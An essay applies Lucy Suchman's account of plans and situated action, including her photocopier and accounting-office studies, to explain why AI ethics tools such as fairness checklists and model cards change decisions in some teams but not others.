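# Suchman's plans and situated action applied to AI ethics tools in organisations

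## Ethics tools in technology companies and the question of whether they are used

Ethics tools are documents or software meant to bring ethical questions into the technical work of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Technology companies have many of these tools, but teams use them very unevenly. Suppose a product team has built a system for ranking job applications and, two weeks before the release, receives a fairness checklist from another department. One item is to check whether the system performs equally well for different groups of applicants. An engineer compares error rates and finds that the system wrongly rejects women more often than men, so the product manager delays the release. A second team receives the same checklist for a similar product. Its manager ticks the item based on an overall accuracy figure the team already had, and the team releases the product on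 time.

Companies usually call this work "responsible AI". *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) defines a tool as anything that helps practitioners and others address ethical issues while they develop or deploy an AI system. Practitioners are people whose job is to build, test, manage or review such systems. The study places these tools between general principles, which are too abstract to apply directly, and mathematical definitions of fairness, which take considerable expertise to apply. "Ethics artefact" is a slightly broader term that also includes statements of principle.

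### The main kinds of ethics artefact

| Kind | Who fills it in | When | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Nobody; company leaders or outside bodies write them | Before any particular project | Teams turn them into tasks for their own system |
| Checklist | The product team, or one member of it | At a set stage, often shortly before release | The team fixes or reports whatever it cannot tick |
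| Toolkit | A data scientist (software) or a group in a workshop (cards, worksheets) | During design, or once there is a model to test | The team changes the design or the model |
| Datasheet | The people who made the data set | When they compile or share it | Later users judge whether the data suit their purpose |
| Model card | The people who trained the model | When they hand it over or release it | Others check its limits before they build on it |
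| Review board | The team completes a form and the board decides | Before approval or launch | The board approves, sets conditions or refuses |

*Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) cites one count of more than 80 published AI ethics guidelines and another of more than 600 pieces of "soft law", meaning rules without legal force. Microsoft's principles, for instance, include the sentence "AI systems should treat all people fairly", which two teams can reasonably turn into quite different tasks.

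The word "toolkit" covers different kinds of resources. The inventory in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* includes a checklist with open-source code for developers (Deon, from the company DrivenData), software with tutorials for data scientists (Google's What If Tool) and a set of AI ethics cards for designers (from the firm IDEO). Using a toolkit may therefore mean testing a model or spending an afternoon in conversation.

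A datasheet records why someone created a data set, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. A model card records who trained a model, on what data, and how well it performs. *Nose to Glass* (2020), a paper on the low uptake of responsible AI tools, repeats a complaint that such documents are "too onerous to create in practice", particularly where nobody can see an immediate benefit. Part of the problem may be that the documents mostly help people other than those who write them.

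A team normally approaches a review board through an artefact, a form describing the system and its risks. Boards differ in how much power they have over a launch, as do the ethics teams that large companies have set up. According to Sadek and colleagues, the ethics teams at companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM usually sit outside the development process, so engineers receive their proposals as one more guideline.

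### One tool, different results

The two hiring teams are invented, but interviews with users of a real tool show similarly varied results. The Data Ethics Canvas is a single page of questions in 15 bubbles, which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, first published in 2017. People downloaded it 3,525 times in 2024. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 of its users in 2025. Two said that working through the canvas had shown a project to be too risky, and the project did not go ahead. Others said the canvas had let a project proceed because the team could now see how to deal with its worries. In other cases it led to entries in a risk register or a written list of challenges for later decisions. People who ran workshops with it often did not know whether anyone had acted afterwards. One interviewee said the canvas identifies a risk but "doesn't link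 to the enforcement work".

Most of these interviewees championed the canvas in their own organisations, and seven worked for the institute that publishes it. The sample therefore leans towards people with something good to report, which makes the uncertainty about follow-up more telling. It also includes few people who received the canvas and put it aside, and none of the users had formally evaluated its effects. So the interviews are better evidence of how widely the consequences of one page of questions can vary than of how often there are none.

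Why, then, does the same artefact change decisions in one team and lie unused in another?

### The usual explanations

Many researchers think ethics tools go unused because of flaws in the tools themselves. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, list abstract language, poor accessibility and too little practical guidance among the common barriers. To address these, they built an open-source website organised by the stages of software development, with a section for the self-driving car industry. They emailed a survey about it to 40 companies in that industry and received nine responses. The respondents found the tool relatable but wanted more detail, more precise instructions and more examples, and often said that the language was still high-level. The survey is limited evidence because it had only nine volunteers and recorded their opinions of the tool,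 not what a team did with it. Still, the result is awkward for the usability explanation, since the researchers had designed the website to fix that problem.

Usability affects whether people pick a tool up. One person whom Worth and colleagues interviewed was put off by the name "playbook", which suggested a lot of reading, and liked the canvas because it was one page. But a tool can be easy to use and still change nothing, and most testing has covered only ease of use. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most reported small qualitative studies, often in a laboratory, of whether people could work with the tool. Few examined effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using the tool and the outcome its makers wanted. The usability explanation has thus received far more research than its rivals, but that research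 has not shown that usable tools change products.

Another explanation is that practitioners do not notice ethical problems or do not know what guidance exists. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) describes scholarship that calls for stronger ethical awareness and professional virtues for this reason. The study of the canvas offers some support, as one interviewee described technical staff with no interest in ethics who began to think about it in their data analysis after a session. A 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues provides evidence against it. Sadek and colleagues report that reading a professional code of ethics made virtually no difference to how software engineers and computer science students responded to eleven work-related ethical decisions. Reading a code once is a weak way to raise awareness, and written scenarios differ from real work, so the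 experiment is stronger evidence against handing out principles than against training in general.

Lack of will is another reason ethics tools go unused. Critics use the phrase "ethics washing" for commitments that a company adopts to look good without changing its priorities. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* describes some companies' frameworks as "reputational window dressing", and adds that few companies with published principles define who is responsible for putting them into daily work. Sadek and colleagues give the example of Meta, which has a principle called "Transparency & Control". In their reading, giving users full control would conflict with Meta's interest in keeping them on the app, so the company offered a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" instead of a way to avoid topics that draw people in.

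Such commercial motives can explain why a whole company buys or writes tools but gives them no authority. They explain less well why two teams in the same company, under the same management, treat the same checklist differently, or what happens when people are committed to the purpose of their work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, and found that their sincere ethical commitment did not lead them to agree on what responsible action required.

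The review by Sadek and colleagues is a fair guide to where the discussion had got to by the mid-2020s. They searched two academic databases and the open web for writing on the limitations of responsible AI, obtained 466 results, and extracted 13 limitations. They kept those that were clearly defined and that at least ten sources mentioned. Five remained:

- the abstract nature of the guidelines
- the difficulty of choosing between values and reconciling them
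- the lack of measures of success
- the fragmentation of AI development across many teams
- the absence of people inside the company who argue for the guidelines and answer for them.

This method measures how often writers make a complaint, not how often the problem occurs in companies, and Sadek and colleagues state that their review is neither exhaustive nor empirical. The list is still useful because it includes problems, such as fragmentation and missing advocacy, that are not faults in any document. *Nose to Glass* made a similar argument in 2020, that the success of even a well-designed tool depends on the norms and incentives of the organisation around it. Yet Sadek and colleagues include several more toolkits among their recommended remedies, and they acknowledge that these examples also largely lack evaluations.

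### Suchman's alternative

Explanations based on usability, awareness and will all assume that if the tool were clear, and people knew of it and wanted to use it, the intended action would follow. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the American anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) gave reason to doubt this, arguing that plans do not determine what people do. "Plan" here covers any statement of how an action is to go or how it went, including procedures and instructions. People work out what to do in response to their particular material and social circumstances, and a plan is one resource among others for doing so. Suchman calls this situated action.

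The checklist item about groups of applicants doesn't specify which groups to compare, what data to use, or how large a difference would justify a delay. A longer item could settle some of this for one product, but the next team would have to interpret its new terms. Suchman wrote in *Plans and Situated Actions* that a plan is useful only if the person acting can "construct a correspondence" between it and what he or she is doing in the actual circumstances. The engineer who compared error rates and the manager who reused the accuracy figure constructed different correspondences. On this account, variation between teams is normal, and no improvement in the wording would remove it. Because both teams had to interpret the item, the account does not by itself explain why the first delayed its release and the second did not. Explaining that requires knowing each team's circumstances, including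 its data, its time and who had the authority to stop a launch.

Suchman joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a doctoral student in 1979, stayed for about two decades, and later became a professor at Lancaster University. The argument about plans began as an anthropology dissertation, which Suchman submitted to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984 (Duguid, 2013, *On rereading*). PARC issued it as a report in February 1985, and Cambridge University Press published it as a book in 1987. A second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, followed in 2007. It reprints the 1987 text almost unchanged, with new footnotes, and adds a chapter on the book's reception and five chapters of new material.

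Suchman's original book criticised the planning model, a view common in the cognitive science of the 1980s that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan the actor already has. The actor starts with a goal, finds a sequence of steps that leads to it from the current state, and performs them. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had built a robot called Shakey on this model. Its planning program worked backwards from the goal through the robot's available actions until it found a path from the current state. Under the planning model, an actor responds to unexpected events by planning again.

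Suchman drew most on ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies how people make their activities orderly and understandable to one another. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, objected to theories in which people simply comply with their culture's norms, and called the person in such theories a "cultural dope". Ethnomethodologists look instead at how people doing something together work out what is going on and what it means. An ethnomethodologist studying a checklist would watch how a team comes to agree that it has dealt with an item.

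Suchman wrote about photocopiers and office work, and others have applied her ideas to AI ethics. There is some support for this in the second edition of her book, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). The first edition concentrated on plans as AI researchers understood them, but in the second she says that "the research object is a much larger class of artifacts". In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how practitioners adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) drew on Suchman and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe to interpret 75 interviews with technologists about whose ethical claims their colleagues take seriously. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) lists six directions for future work, including "located accountability", Suchman's idea that designers answer for a technology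 from their own partial position in making it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel use the 2007 edition in their study of anti-trafficking systems.

The two settings differ in whether the instructions serve their users' goals, which matters for all these applications. The people Suchman filmed at the photocopier wanted copies, and the instructions were there to help them. A team that receives a fairness checklist two weeks before a release wants to release its product, and the checklist may hinder that. Some of what looks like interpretation in such a team may be reluctance, so lack of will may still be part of the explanation.

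## Plans and situated action: Suchman's argument and the photocopier study

In the early 1980s, Xerox's customers had trouble using a large photocopier, and unwillingness cannot explain why. Xerox advertised the machine with a figure in a white lab coat and promised that users need only press the green start button. Customers complained that it was "too complicated", and service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, to PARC to ask the researchers for advice. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. She could see that they were confused but could not tell why, so she decided she needed video.

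Her colleagues agreed to install one of the copiers at PARC, where she filmed co-workers trying to use it. These scientists and engineers had difficulty too. In the 2007 edition, Suchman attributes their trouble to the unfamiliarity of the machine, not to a general lack of technical skill. They had to work out what the instructions meant for the objects in front of them. Her explanation of why they had to do this begins with what a plan is, and it applies to any set of instructions, including a fairness checklist.

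### The argument about plans

In the planning model, a plan is a hierarchy of instructions that controls the order of a person's operations, as a program does for a computer. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram gave this definition in 1960. Suchman objected that writers in this tradition treated two claims as one. People do describe one another's behaviour in terms of goals and plans, but it does not follow that a plan in the actor's head produced the behaviour. For example, a driver who brakes when a child runs into the road acts on purpose, but few people would say that the driver had planned to brake.

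The robot Shakey shows what happens when designers treat a plan as if it were the action. A program called PLANEX monitored Shakey's progress through the plan, not the robot's actual movements. Each time PLANEX executed a step, it recorded the corresponding move as made. It also added a small margin of error to the robot's estimated position, and once the total grew large enough, it triggered a camera to find out where Shakey was. A company that measures its ethics work by counting ticked checklist items similarly assumes that each ticked item reflects work done, and it may have no way to check.

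Suchman's own account starts with the plans people make before they act. People cannot foresee the circumstances they will face, so their plans leave a great deal open. She borrows an example from the AI researcher James Allen. Turning on a light usually means flipping a switch, but in a basement it may mean tightening the bulb, and in an old house, hitting the wall. Someone can intend to turn on the light without knowing which it will be. Sometimes people do not even know their goal in advance. They come across something they want and then describe their earlier steps as having led there all along.

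The vagueness is therefore useful, and Suchman criticised cognitive scientists for treating it as a defect that a more detailed plan would remove. A plan listing every way to turn on a light would be longer, but its user would still have to find out which kind of light was in the room.

People also use plans to describe an action after it is over, and these descriptions leave out the improvisation. Suchman cites a study in which Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes watched third-grade pupils carry out a science experiment with two equivalent pans of water. One child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second. The pupils decided that the second pan was "luckier", and soon nobody would use the other. Luck was not part of the instructions, so anyone who explained the successful result by saying that the pupils had followed the instructions would treat the choice of pan as irrelevant,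 along with everything else the instructions left out. This usually does no harm, but when an experiment fails, an unrecorded detail may turn out to have mattered.

Suchman makes a related point with a story that the philosopher John Searle took from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he takes. At the end the two lists are identical. The man's list gives what he was supposed to buy and the detective's gives what he took, but neither describes how he shopped, such as which aisles he went down or how he chose between brands.

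The remaining premise is that language is indexical, which means that an expression's meaning depends on the situation in which someone uses it. For example, a note on an office door that reads "back in ten minutes" is little help to a visitor who does not know when its author wrote it. Linguists and philosophers usually reserve the term for words such as "I", "here" and "now", but Suchman followed Garfinkel and his fellow sociologist Harvey Sacks in extending it to all language in use. Her example comes from the linguist John Gumperz. One secretary asks another, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?" The other tells her to go ahead and take her break. Nobody has mentioned a break, yet both understand the question as a request to mind the office. One could write a rule that such a question around break time counts as a request to mind the office, but Gumperz thought such rules would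 cover too few situations and still not be specific enough to predict what people say.

In practice, speakers say enough for the occasion and leave an unstated "et cetera" at the end, which the listener fills in from the circumstances. Instructions work the same way. "Place your original face down on the glass" relies on the reader to know which sheet is the original and which part of the machine is the glass. Garfinkel thought it was a mistake to complain about this incompleteness, like complaining that a building's walls block the view of what holds up the roof.

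An exercise that Garfinkel set his students suggests that even a patient writer could not spell out the "et cetera". He asked them to take a simple conversation and write on the left of a page what the speakers had said, and on the right what they had understood themselves to be talking about. The students asked how much he wanted. He kept demanding more accuracy and clarity, and finally told them to assume that he would know only what he could read literally on the page. He reported that they then "gave up with the complaint that the task was impossible".

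In Suchman's view, continuing would not have helped the students finish, because each explanation they wrote itself needed explaining, so the list of things to write grew as they worked. They were producing new descriptions because somebody had asked for them, not copying out shared knowledge that had lain behind the conversation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gives an everyday example. A man who dashes out of his office does not first consider whether the floor continues on the other side of the door, but if someone stopped him and asked, he would agree that he had believed it did.

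The exercise is a classroom demonstration in which the instructor could always ask for more detail, whereas in ordinary life people stop asking when they know enough to go on. It supports the claim that no description is complete in itself, but it does not show that descriptions are usually inadequate for their purpose, and Suchman did not say they were.

She concluded from this that a plan neither determines the course of an action nor adequately reconstructs it. She added that this matters little in practice, since people get by perfectly well, and becomes crucial only for a science of action. Her argument is stronger against the idea that a plan can specify an action completely than against the idea that it can settle part of one. Suppose a company's rule forbids a launch if error rates for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. The rule leaves much open, including which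 data to use. But once a team has accepted a measured difference of ten points, the rule clearly forbids the launch. Kjeld Schmidt later made a similar objection, and the cognitive scientists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the kind of model Suchman had attacked.

### Navigators and a canoe

The 1985 report opens with a passage by the anthropologist Gerald Berreman, who supervised Suchman's dissertation. It summarises an article by Thomas Gladwin about navigation in Truk, a group of islands in the western Pacific, and compares European and Trukese navigators. A European navigator charts a course according to general principles and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he must change the plan before he responds. A Trukese navigator sets off with a destination but no charted course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars, the clouds and the sound of the water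 on the side of the boat. He can point towards the destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course.

The example separates two abilities that are easy to confuse, steering a boat and explaining how one steers it. The Trukese navigator can steer but can't explain how. The European navigator seems able to do both, because the chart supplies a ready explanation. An observer who judged skill by the quality of the explanation would underestimate the Trukese navigator.

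Suchman writes that the essential nature of situated action, "however planned or unplanned, is Trukese". Her contrast between the two navigators therefore does not separate planned from improvised action, or one kind of person from another, though readers can easily take it that way. The European also has to handle a particular boat in a particular sea, and his chart does not do that for him. Gladwin had written that, with a plan and the right equipment, the European could carry out the voyage "with a minimum of thought". Suchman argues that this describes the chart better than the sailing. The passage is weak evidence, since it briefly summarises someone else's article to introduce a contrast, so her argument has to rest on other grounds.

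In her 1987 book, Suchman uses the example of canoeing to explain what plans are for. Before running a stretch of rapids, a canoeist may study the water from above and choose a route between the rocks. Once the canoe is in the current, getting through depends on skill in handling it. Buteau, in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, quotes her explanation that the plan is meant to help the canoeist "obtain the best possible position from which to use those embodied skills".

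The canoe example improves on the navigators because the same person plans and improvises, and because it shows that planning is useful, since a canoeist who had not looked at the river first would probably do worse. It also misleads, in a different way. Rapids leave no time to consult the plan again, so the example suggests that planning stops where action starts. A product team can reopen a checklist halfway through its work, argue about an item and change course. The team may well also be asked to show that it completed the checklist, whereas nobody asks the canoeist to show that the descent matched the route. The photocopier study, unlike either example, deals with a plan that one group of people writes for another, because the machine's designers wrote the instructions and strangers had to follow them.

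### How the photocopier study worked

While Suchman was studying the copier, her colleagues at PARC were trying to fix it. Richard Fikes, who had also worked on Shakey's planning program, designed an "expert help system" that displayed instructions on a screen attached to the machine. It was meant to be more like a human coach than a manual, giving users each piece of advice when they needed it.

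The user answered questions about the originals and the copies required, such as whether the document was bound. The program used the answers to select a plan for the job, which it displayed in steps. Each display ended with an action that the machine's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, and the next display appeared once they detected it. The design depended on the assumption that a user who follows the instructions is carrying out the plan, so that the machine's state indicates how far the user has got.

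The program began at the last step, rather than running through the steps in order, and checked whether the machine met the conditions for it. If not, it went back to whichever earlier step would satisfy the missing condition and showed the instructions for that step. The method worked well when two users had to repeat a job because their original was larger than standard paper. The document was still on the glass and the cover was closed, so the program skipped the instructions for opening the cover, placing the document and closing the cover, and went straight to the start button, as the users had predicted.

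The same pair later had trouble making two-sided copies of a bound document. Users first had to make a loose master copy, page by page, and then feed it through the machine. The two had finished the master, but the pages of their final copies came out in the wrong order and they wanted to try again. They still saw themselves as copying a bound document, so they left the job description as it was, and the program displayed the instructions for making a master copy. One of them expected it to carry on "after it realizes that we've done all that". When nothing had happened after eight seconds, they lifted part of the machine and put it down again, hoping it would register the step as done. Eventually they told the machine that the document was not bound. Their original answer fitted their overall purpose but no longer described what they were doing at that moment.

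Suchman recorded such encounters with as little interference as possible. She chose tasks that had caused trouble in real offices, gave them to people who had never used the system, and left them alone with it. She encouraged participants to work in pairs but did not require it. Two people operating a machine together have to tell each other what they think is happening, what they have done and what should come next, so they produce a running commentary without prompting from a researcher.

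She then transcribed the videotapes in four columns. The first held the user's actions that the machine could not detect, and the second held those it could. The third held what the machine made available to the user, and the fourth held the designer's reason for it. The user and the machine shared only the middle two columns. Nearly everything that let Suchman understand the users' behaviour, including their talk, their hesitations and their pointing at the wrong part, belonged in the first column. The users could not see the designer's reasons in the fourth.

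People nevertheless treated the displays as if they were replies in a conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum had met the same tendency in the 1960s with DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentioned a long boat ride and the therapist answered "Tell me about boats", the patient would assume that the therapist had some purpose in asking. In the copier study, users took a new instruction as confirmation that their last action had been right, and a long silence as a sign that they still had something to do. One pair, told to remove the copies from the output tray, took the documents from the document handler instead, waited 15 seconds, then looked again and found the right tray.

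These habits helped in that case but caused harm in others. One instruction asked users to slide the document cover to the left until it latched. On several of the tapes, users closed a much larger part of the machine instead. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so the program displayed the earlier instruction to open that part. In conversation, people do not usually respond to a mistake by going back to an earlier request as though nothing had happened, so the users had no reason to expect the program to do so. One woman assumed from the new display that her partner had done the step correctly, but her partner was less sure about having slid anything to the left and said, "I just banged it down."

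### The garden path and the false alarm

Suchman named two kinds of misunderstanding. In one, the garden path, the user makes an error that nobody notices at the time, and carries on. In her example, two people wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. The table follows her four columns, in shortened form.

| Users' actions that the machine could not detect | Actions that it could detect | What the machine displayed or did | Design rationale |
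|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded | They put a single page in the document handler | Instruction to press Start | The originals are in place |
| One looks for the button on the machine; the other points to it on the screen | They select Start | Four copies, then an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| One asks, "So it made four of the first?" and looks at the screen | None | No change | The originals are still in the handler |
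| She holds the second page over the handler and asks whether the screen says to put it in yet | She has taken out the first page | Instruction to remove the copies | The handler is empty |
| She treats the second page as the next part of the job | She puts the second page in | Instruction to remove the originals, again | There is a document in the handler |

The error came at the start. This copier needed all the pages at once, but people were used to older machines that took them one at a time. The designer had foreseen the problem, and the instruction told users to load all their originals. Nothing on the tape suggests that the two consulted the instruction. Suchman suspects that people often ignore instructions because they believe they already know what to do.

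After that, everything seemed to go well. A single page satisfied the condition for the next step, because the sensors could detect a document but not whether it was complete, and the new instruction seemed to confirm that the users had loaded the machine correctly. A person standing beside them would have understood the trouble at once from the question "So it made four of the first?" The display showed only that the copies had been made, which was true on either understanding of the job. By the time an instruction clearly conflicted with what the users had done, calling for the removal of a page that one of them had just put in, the original mistake was several steps back. Even then, she made the instruction fit by reasoning that she had indeed moved the original and put the second page in its place.

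Suchman admitted that a designer could easily imagine a test for this error, such as a check for more than one page. She argued that an observer learns what users intend from their talk, and that a test is a substitute for this. She expected some versions of the problem to be easier to test for than others.

A fairness checklist can also produce garden paths. In the invented hiring example, the manager ticked the item about different groups of applicants based on an overall accuracy figure, while the engineer ticked it after comparing error rates. A reviewer who receives only the form can't tell the two ticks apart. If the reviewer approves the manager's form, the manager has reason to think that overall accuracy was the right thing to check, and will probably use it again. Unlike the photocopier, a reviewer can ask which figure lies behind the tick, and a company can decide whether its review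 procedures leave room for that question.

The false alarm is the reverse case, in which users have done everything correctly but believe that something has gone wrong. Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They copied the first page for the master, as the instructions required, and one sheet came out. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said. The other asked what they should do then, and both studied the display. It showed the next step of the procedure, because the machine was in the correct state. This didn't answer the users' question, because they wanted to know how to fix what they took to be a fault.

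The display had outlined the whole procedure at the start, but the pair had evidently not understood from it that the master was only an intermediate stage. One of their theories was that the machine would make the other four copies by itself, so they waited. After 11 seconds they decided they would have to go through the whole procedure five times. Each theory was a sensible response to what they could see. Ethics tools with several stages could easily cause similar alarms. A team that has just listed every possible harm of its product may take the length of the list as a verdict on the product, when the tool's makers meant the list as material for the next stage.

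Suchman called her study "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". She studied a single machine, and picked tasks that were likely to cause trouble and people who were new to the system. The tapes therefore do not show how often users fail or whether experienced users have the same problems. In 2007, she described the work as a close study of exercises in following instructions, as distinct from the use of a copier in an ordinary office amid other business. These limits hardly affect her main point. The planning model implies that people with a clear goal and a correct plan only have to carry it out. The people on the tapes had both, yet they still had to find out, step by step, what the plan meant. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that people do this work, but not that it decides the outcome when they know the tool well.

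Some of the trouble also came from the technology of the time. Suchman wrote in 2007 that her analysis applied equally to the latest conversational interfaces. That is now out of date, because an AI assistant can answer a spoken question such as "So it made four of the first?", which the copier could not register. But instructions are incomplete regardless of what the machine can detect, and a paper checklist cannot detect anything.

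### What the argument does not claim

Some of Suchman's early wording can be read as making a stronger claim than her argument supports. The abstract of the 1985 report describes situated action as made up of "necessarily ad hoc responses", and a reader who stopped there might conclude that plans do not matter. But she was criticising a theory of how minds produce action, not advising offices to throw away their procedures. Duguid places the book among the principled challenges to "strong" AI, the view that computers can do whatever humans can.

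In 2007 Suchman described the original book as an intervention at a particular historical moment, but thought its argument still held. She used footnotes in the new edition partly to clarify wording that had "proven problematic in ways that I did not foresee".

Plans can still be useful in Suchman's account. Her 1985 report compares a plan to a map, which is more convenient because it leaves out most of the terrain, and can do so because travellers will have the terrain in front of them. Rules can also matter a great deal without dictating what anyone does. Suchman cites research by Maxwell Atkinson and Paul Drew on courtroom questioning, where counsel asks the questions and the witness must answer. In one rape trial, counsel asked the witness to confirm that she had been in the woods with the defendant. She said yes, and counsel stayed silent for seven seconds before the next question. The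 silence worked as a comment on her answer for the jury to hear. No rule called for it, but the rule about turns made it possible because nobody else was entitled to fill the pause.

Suchman also did not hold that action is random, since her study of the videotapes depended on there being order to find. By "ad hoc" she meant fitted to the occasion. The copier users had reasons for nearly everything they did, and the woman who loaded her second page was following an orderly procedure for a different kind of machine. Suchman argued that researchers lacked a good description of how people organise their actions because they had assumed that the organisation must come from a plan.

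For Suchman, every action is situated, including following a plan closely. Writing a plan is situated too, because the people who draft a checklist have particular products, colleagues and worries in mind. The misunderstanding most likely to cause confusion about ethics tools is that some actions are planned and others situated, which would mean that only a team that departs from its checklist is improvising. Since all action is situated, it makes little sense to ask whether a team followed the plan or acted on the situation. One can instead ask how much the plan contributed, which may be a great deal in one team and almost nothing in another.

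In 2007 Suchman restated the problem more carefully than she had in the 1980s. She wrote that prescriptive representations, such as plans, instructions and procedures, presuppose forms of action "that they cannot fully specify", which allows that they specify part of it. She also made clear that improving an interface or a set of instructions can be worthwhile, but users will still have to make sense of them. A company that buys new equipment and expects no interruption to its employees' work has overlooked the time and support they need to fit the equipment into what they do. Employees need the same time and support to use an ethics toolkit, and a checklist that arrives two weeks before a release leaves them almost no time to fit it into their work.

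The later work also gives more attention to what plans do among people who work together. A chapter Suchman added in 2007 surveys research on plans and other artefacts that people use to bring order to social life. The lecture *Practice and its Overflows* (Suchman, 2011) discusses the schedule at an airport's centre of coordination. Staff use the schedule to organise their work as they do it, and it also sets a standard for what the work should achieve. A canoeist's route down the rapids has only the first function. A checklist normally has both, so a team that uses one has to do its work and also be able to show that the work matches the list.

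## Following a procedure and producing its record

Suchman found reason to doubt that a tidy file shows what an auditor may assume, that somebody carried out the procedure step by step and the documents accumulated along the way. She did so before she filmed anyone at a photocopier, in a study of an accounting office that controlled payments for several sites of a large corporation. She recorded conversations there in the summer of 1979 and published the study in 1983 as *Office Procedure as Practical Action*.

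Computer scientists at the time wanted to automate offices, but office workers described their procedures so loosely that even routine clerical work was hard to turn into a sequence of instructions. Suchman wanted to know what a procedure meant to the people who used it. She worked from audio tapes because people tend to make their work sound tidier in interviews.

### An overdue bill

The procedure for paying a supplier had seven steps:

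1. The purchasing department issues a purchase order, with copies for the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office.
2. The accounting office puts its copy in a temporary file.
3. As the goods arrive, the receiving department marks them off on its own copy and sends the accounting office a copy of that, called the receiver.
4. The supplier's invoice arrives by post, and a clerk matches it with the purchase order and the receiver.
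5. The clerk checks the prices, quantities, tax and account numbers.
6. If everything agrees, the office prepares the payment.
7. The clerk attaches the invoice, purchase order and receiver to a copy of the cheque and puts them in the paid file.

When a supplier delivered in instalments, the clerk noted each payment in the margin of the purchase order and returned it to the temporary file until the last bill came in.

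In the case Suchman recorded, a supplier had sent a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The office could have paid it at once, but first had to establish that it owed the money. The purchase order, along with any notes in its margin, was missing, and the other documents were confusing.

| Items | Evidence of delivery | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Receiver | Invoice in the paid file |
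| 8 | Receiver and packing slips | Invoice in the paid file |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Receiver and packing slips, attached to the invoice for item 8 | None |
| 6 and 7 | Receiver | None; the past-due invoice asks for it |

According to its records, the office had received six items without paying for them. Yet the supplier said that payment for items 6 and 7 would complete the order. The clerk and her supervisor concluded that there must be a record of another payment. The supervisor searched the folder of past payments to the supplier while the clerk reread the documents they already had. She noticed that the past-due invoice was numbered as the third bill for this order. The file held the other two, so perhaps no bill was missing.

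Then she saw that the invoice for item 8 was headed page 2 and that page 1 was missing. Page 2 listed three units of item 8 for $156 and tax of $117, which was far too much for those goods alone. The tax had to cover the goods on page 1 as well, and these had to be items 1, 2, 4 and 5, which had arrived with item 8. The office had paid the whole invoice, so it owed money only for items 6 and 7, as the supplier had said.

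The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier, promise payment for those two items and ask for the missing page in return. According to Suchman, the office paid by "acting as though the record were complete" and filled in the documents afterwards. She describes this practice as central to record-keeping.

### Why completing the file late was not faking

Once page 1 arrived, the file would look much as step 7 requires, with no trace of the search or the puzzle over the tax. Suchman concludes that workers produce the order in their records, and that it does not simply result from carrying out the steps. A standard procedure mainly specifies the outcome, and workers have to work out how to reach it in each case. She adds that they do not "fake" the appearance of order. Putting the record in order is how they show that they have met the procedure's requirements.

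She states this last point more than she argues for it, but the case gives reasons to accept it. The goods had arrived, the office had paid for them, and the supplier had a copy of the missing page. The clerk asked for that page instead of typing a substitute. Page 1 might have listed different goods, which would have shown that the clerk's explanation was wrong. Someone who had invented a payment would have avoided asking the supplier to confirm it.

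The clerk could work out what had happened because several parties had produced documents separately. The supplier wrote the invoices and the receiving department marked off the deliveries, so comparing the two sets of papers revealed gaps in either. The office also expected audits, and its files had to make sense at any time to what Suchman calls "critical strangers". She notes that accounting has more explicit standards for a good record than a psychiatric clinic or a welfare office. Most AI documentation resembles the clinic's records in that nobody has settled what counts as a sufficient answer. The team that built the system also usually writes the whole record.

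The study covers one episode in one office, and Suchman meant it to be suggestive. Kjeld Schmidt later objected to drawing general conclusions from a case in which the procedure had broken down. But the tapes of this single case are enough to show that a file can be accurate and complete without being a by-product of the steps it documents.

### The copier on a barge

Two AI researchers at PARC had already drawn a similar distinction in *On Supporting the Use of Procedures in Office Work* (1980). Richard Fikes, who designed the photocopier's help system, and Austin Henderson argued that carrying out an office procedure is "different in kind" from a computer executing a program. An office worker can ignore a requirement, renegotiate it, pass the task to someone else or invent another way of doing it. The worker also has to decide what to do about phrases such as "include any other pertinent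 data".

Their main example, which they elaborated from a case in Eleanor Wynn's research, concerns the address field on a form. A clerk taking a telephone order for copier supplies asked for the machine's address, and the customer explained that the machine was on an ocean-going barge. The clerk entered a telephone number instead, with a note to call it when the delivery was due. The billing clerk needed to know whether to charge California sales tax, so he rang the number, learned that the delivery would take place in California, and added this to the field. Finally, the shipping clerk rang again and filled in the address.

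The first clerk found a good substitute for the address because he knew how the shipping clerk would use it. He apparently did not know about the tax, so his note did not cover it. Similarly, a team filling in an ethics form can write a useful answer to a question that fits badly only if it knows how the reviewer will use the answer.

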